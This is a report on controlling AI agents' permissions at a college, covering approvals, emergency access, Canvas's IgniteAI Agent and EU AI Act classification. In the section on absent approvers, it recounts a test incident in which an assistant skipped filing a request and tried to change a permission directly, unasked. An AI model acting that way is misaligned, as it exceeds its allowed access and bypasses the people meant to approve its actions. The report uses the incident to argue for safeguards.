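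Some products already let staff approve agent jobs in batches. *Enhancements to Jobs Approvals* (Stephenson, 2025) describes a bulk view where staff can select several jobs and approve them together. This is reasonable for 60 identical moves, especially if the page highlights any that cause a timetable clash. It would be a poor way to approve 60 transcripts for 60 different schools, because the clerk has to check each recipient separately.

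Limiting the results of each search doesn't limit how many users an agent can retrieve over a whole job. MangoApps' *Platform Admin Agent*, a page about an agent for workplace administrators, gives a maximum of 50 users per search. That cap is sensible, but 20 searches could still return 1,000 users, so Larkfield's job permission also needs a cap on the total.

### Work across several offices

When a student withdraws from the college, the registrar ends her enrolments, the financial aid office recalculates her grant and the housing office ends her room contract. An agent that did all of this would need permissions from three offices, and anyone who hijacked it could use them all.

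The offices can share a case without sharing their permissions. Once a clerk approves the student's withdrawal, fixed code opens a case with her student number and last day. Each office then makes its own changes, using its own account and approver. Financial aid isn't told that she left for medical reasons unless its own rules require that fact. The case covers one student, and the access it gives ends after ten working days.

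This makes it easier for part of the work to stall. If housing never opens the case, for example, a student could keep paying for a room she has left. Someone in the registrar's office should therefore be responsible for the case and get an alert about any part still unfinished after five days.

### When the approver is away

Vuppala's article begins with an incident from his team's testing. An assistant could file access requests but was not supposed to grant access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to.

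Larkfield's agent would fail if it tried this, since it has no credential for releases. The staff would then be under pressure to find a workaround. Birch might leave his password with a colleague, or Doyle might suspend approvals until Birch returns. Either would give the colleague or the agent far more authority than the work requires.

Naming a deputy in advance avoids both. The deputy has permission to approve up to 20 transcripts a day, only while Birch is on leave. If neither Birch nor the deputy answers a request within one working day, it lapses. The queue should warn Ruth after half a day so that she can phone the office before Hadley's deadline.

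### Emergency access

A hospital might ask at two in the morning for the phone number of an unconscious student's family. No row in the schedule covers this request, and none should, because an attacker would write the same kind of urgent story and the agent has no reliable way to check it. A member of staff can verify the request by ringing the hospital back on its public number.

Larkfield can keep an emergency account for staff only. The duty officer opens it with a passkey and enters a reason, which immediately alerts Doyle and campus security. The account must cover every student because nobody knows in advance who will need help. To limit this access, it shows only family contact details, for at most three students, and closes after 30 minutes. Doyle reviews every use the next working day.

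An outage may justify raising the limit temporarily. Suppose the release service is down for two days before an application deadline, leaving 80 approved transcripts unsent. At 10 an hour, sending them would take most of a working day. Doyle and the IT office could raise the limit to 40 an hour for three hours, with a total cap of 80 and every approval still required. During those three hours, an intruder in the release service could send up to 40 transcripts, instead of 10, in the 15 minutes between the first report of trouble and the shutdown. That risk may be acceptable for an afternoon, but not for a whole term.

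Stopping the service should be much easier than widening its access. Any clerk should be able to pause releases without asking for approval, since a mistaken pause only causes some delay.

### IgniteAI Agent

Instructure launched IgniteAI Agent, an assistant inside Canvas, on 12 March 2026, initially in the United States and Latin America, after a preview for administrators in January (Instructure, 2026). The agent can use more than 500 of Canvas's programming interfaces to carry out tasks that staff describe. It can create pages and assignments, change due dates, group students and send messages. For administrators, it can also perform bulk actions and manage configurations, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-01-17* (2026).

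IgniteAI Agent works with the permissions of whoever is using it. Instructure's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent* tells staff that it can do "anything you're able to do in Canvas". In the earlier notation, A is so large that A ∩ P is nearly all of P. An instructor's agent can reach every course she can open, including those from past years, and an administrator's could reach most of the college. Immuta, a company that sells data access controls, instead bases an agent's access on a policy written for the agent, even when the user has administrator rights.

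Instructure deliberately prevents the agent from changing grades in the Gradebook, according to its *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do*. The agent can still read marks and act on them. In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, it finds the students who scored below 70 per cent, creates a remedial assignment for them and messages them in the instructor's name. It can also change due dates, which could alter a student's mark in a course with automatic late penalties.

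Before acting, the agent shows the user a draft and where the change will be made, with buttons to approve or reject it, and warns the user before overwriting anything. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-23* (2026) introduced this screen. The presenter in the video had to approve every step of a long job and called this "a lot of babysitting"; Instructure is working on batch approval. The same person requests and approves the work, so there is no separation of duties, which is fine for a draft page but less so for a message to 200 students. The agent stops if the user closes it or leaves the page, so it can't keep working unattended.

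Administrators can turn the agent on separately for themselves and for instructors. The main switch is off by default, but Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-11* (2026) states that administrators' permission to use the agent is now on by default. A college that turns on the main switch should therefore check which administrators can now use the agent. The video and the launch announcement describe switches for departments and courses, but the release notes list no configuration for subaccounts, the divisions Canvas uses for departments. Larkfield would have to test in its own copy of Canvas whether it can control the agent at these levels.

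These switches control who gets the agent. The release notes don't describe one that stops the agent from messaging students while leaving it otherwise available. A college could remove the user's messaging permission, but then she couldn't send messages herself either. Administrators could instead use the agent only from a second account with an ordinary teaching role. Larkfield should also ask whether the Canvas log separates the agent's actions from the user's.

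### When the EU AI Act applies

A college in the European Union also has to check whether an agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include human oversight and record-keeping. European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples, makes the dividing line fairly clear:

| What the system does | Classification |
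|---|---|
| Answers general questions about how to apply | Not high-risk |
| Extracts data from applicants' transcripts and sorts their files | Exempt, if it doesn't profile applicants |
| Evaluates applications or decides who is eligible for a scholarship | High-risk |
| Averages marks that teachers have already given | Exempt |
| Proposes marks that count towards a final result | High-risk |
| Advises staff on the right course level for a new student | High-risk |
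| Analyses behaviour to detect cheating during an online exam | High-risk |

The exemptions cover work such as narrow procedural tasks and preparation for a human decision. They don't apply if the system does profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The law firm Freshfields notes that having a person make the final decision doesn't create an exemption. Dividing an admissions decision among several agents wouldn't create one either, since another firm, Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

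The registrar's agent sends transcripts and moves students between sections at their request, and neither task matches any of the high-risk examples. The agent would become high-risk if the admissions office used it to rank applicants. The tutor does not appear to be high-risk while its feedback goes only to the student. If the instructor used its reports on students to help decide their grades, it would probably be high-risk, because the Commission classifies a similar learning assistant that way.

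Whether a product counts as high-risk depends on the supplier's description as well as the college's use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a product sold for almost any purpose is high-risk unless its documents consistently exclude the high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. A college that gives an ordinary product a high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of its provider. The purpose in the identity entry should therefore exclude admissions, grading and placement by name, and the enforcement point should block the tools used for them.

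The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
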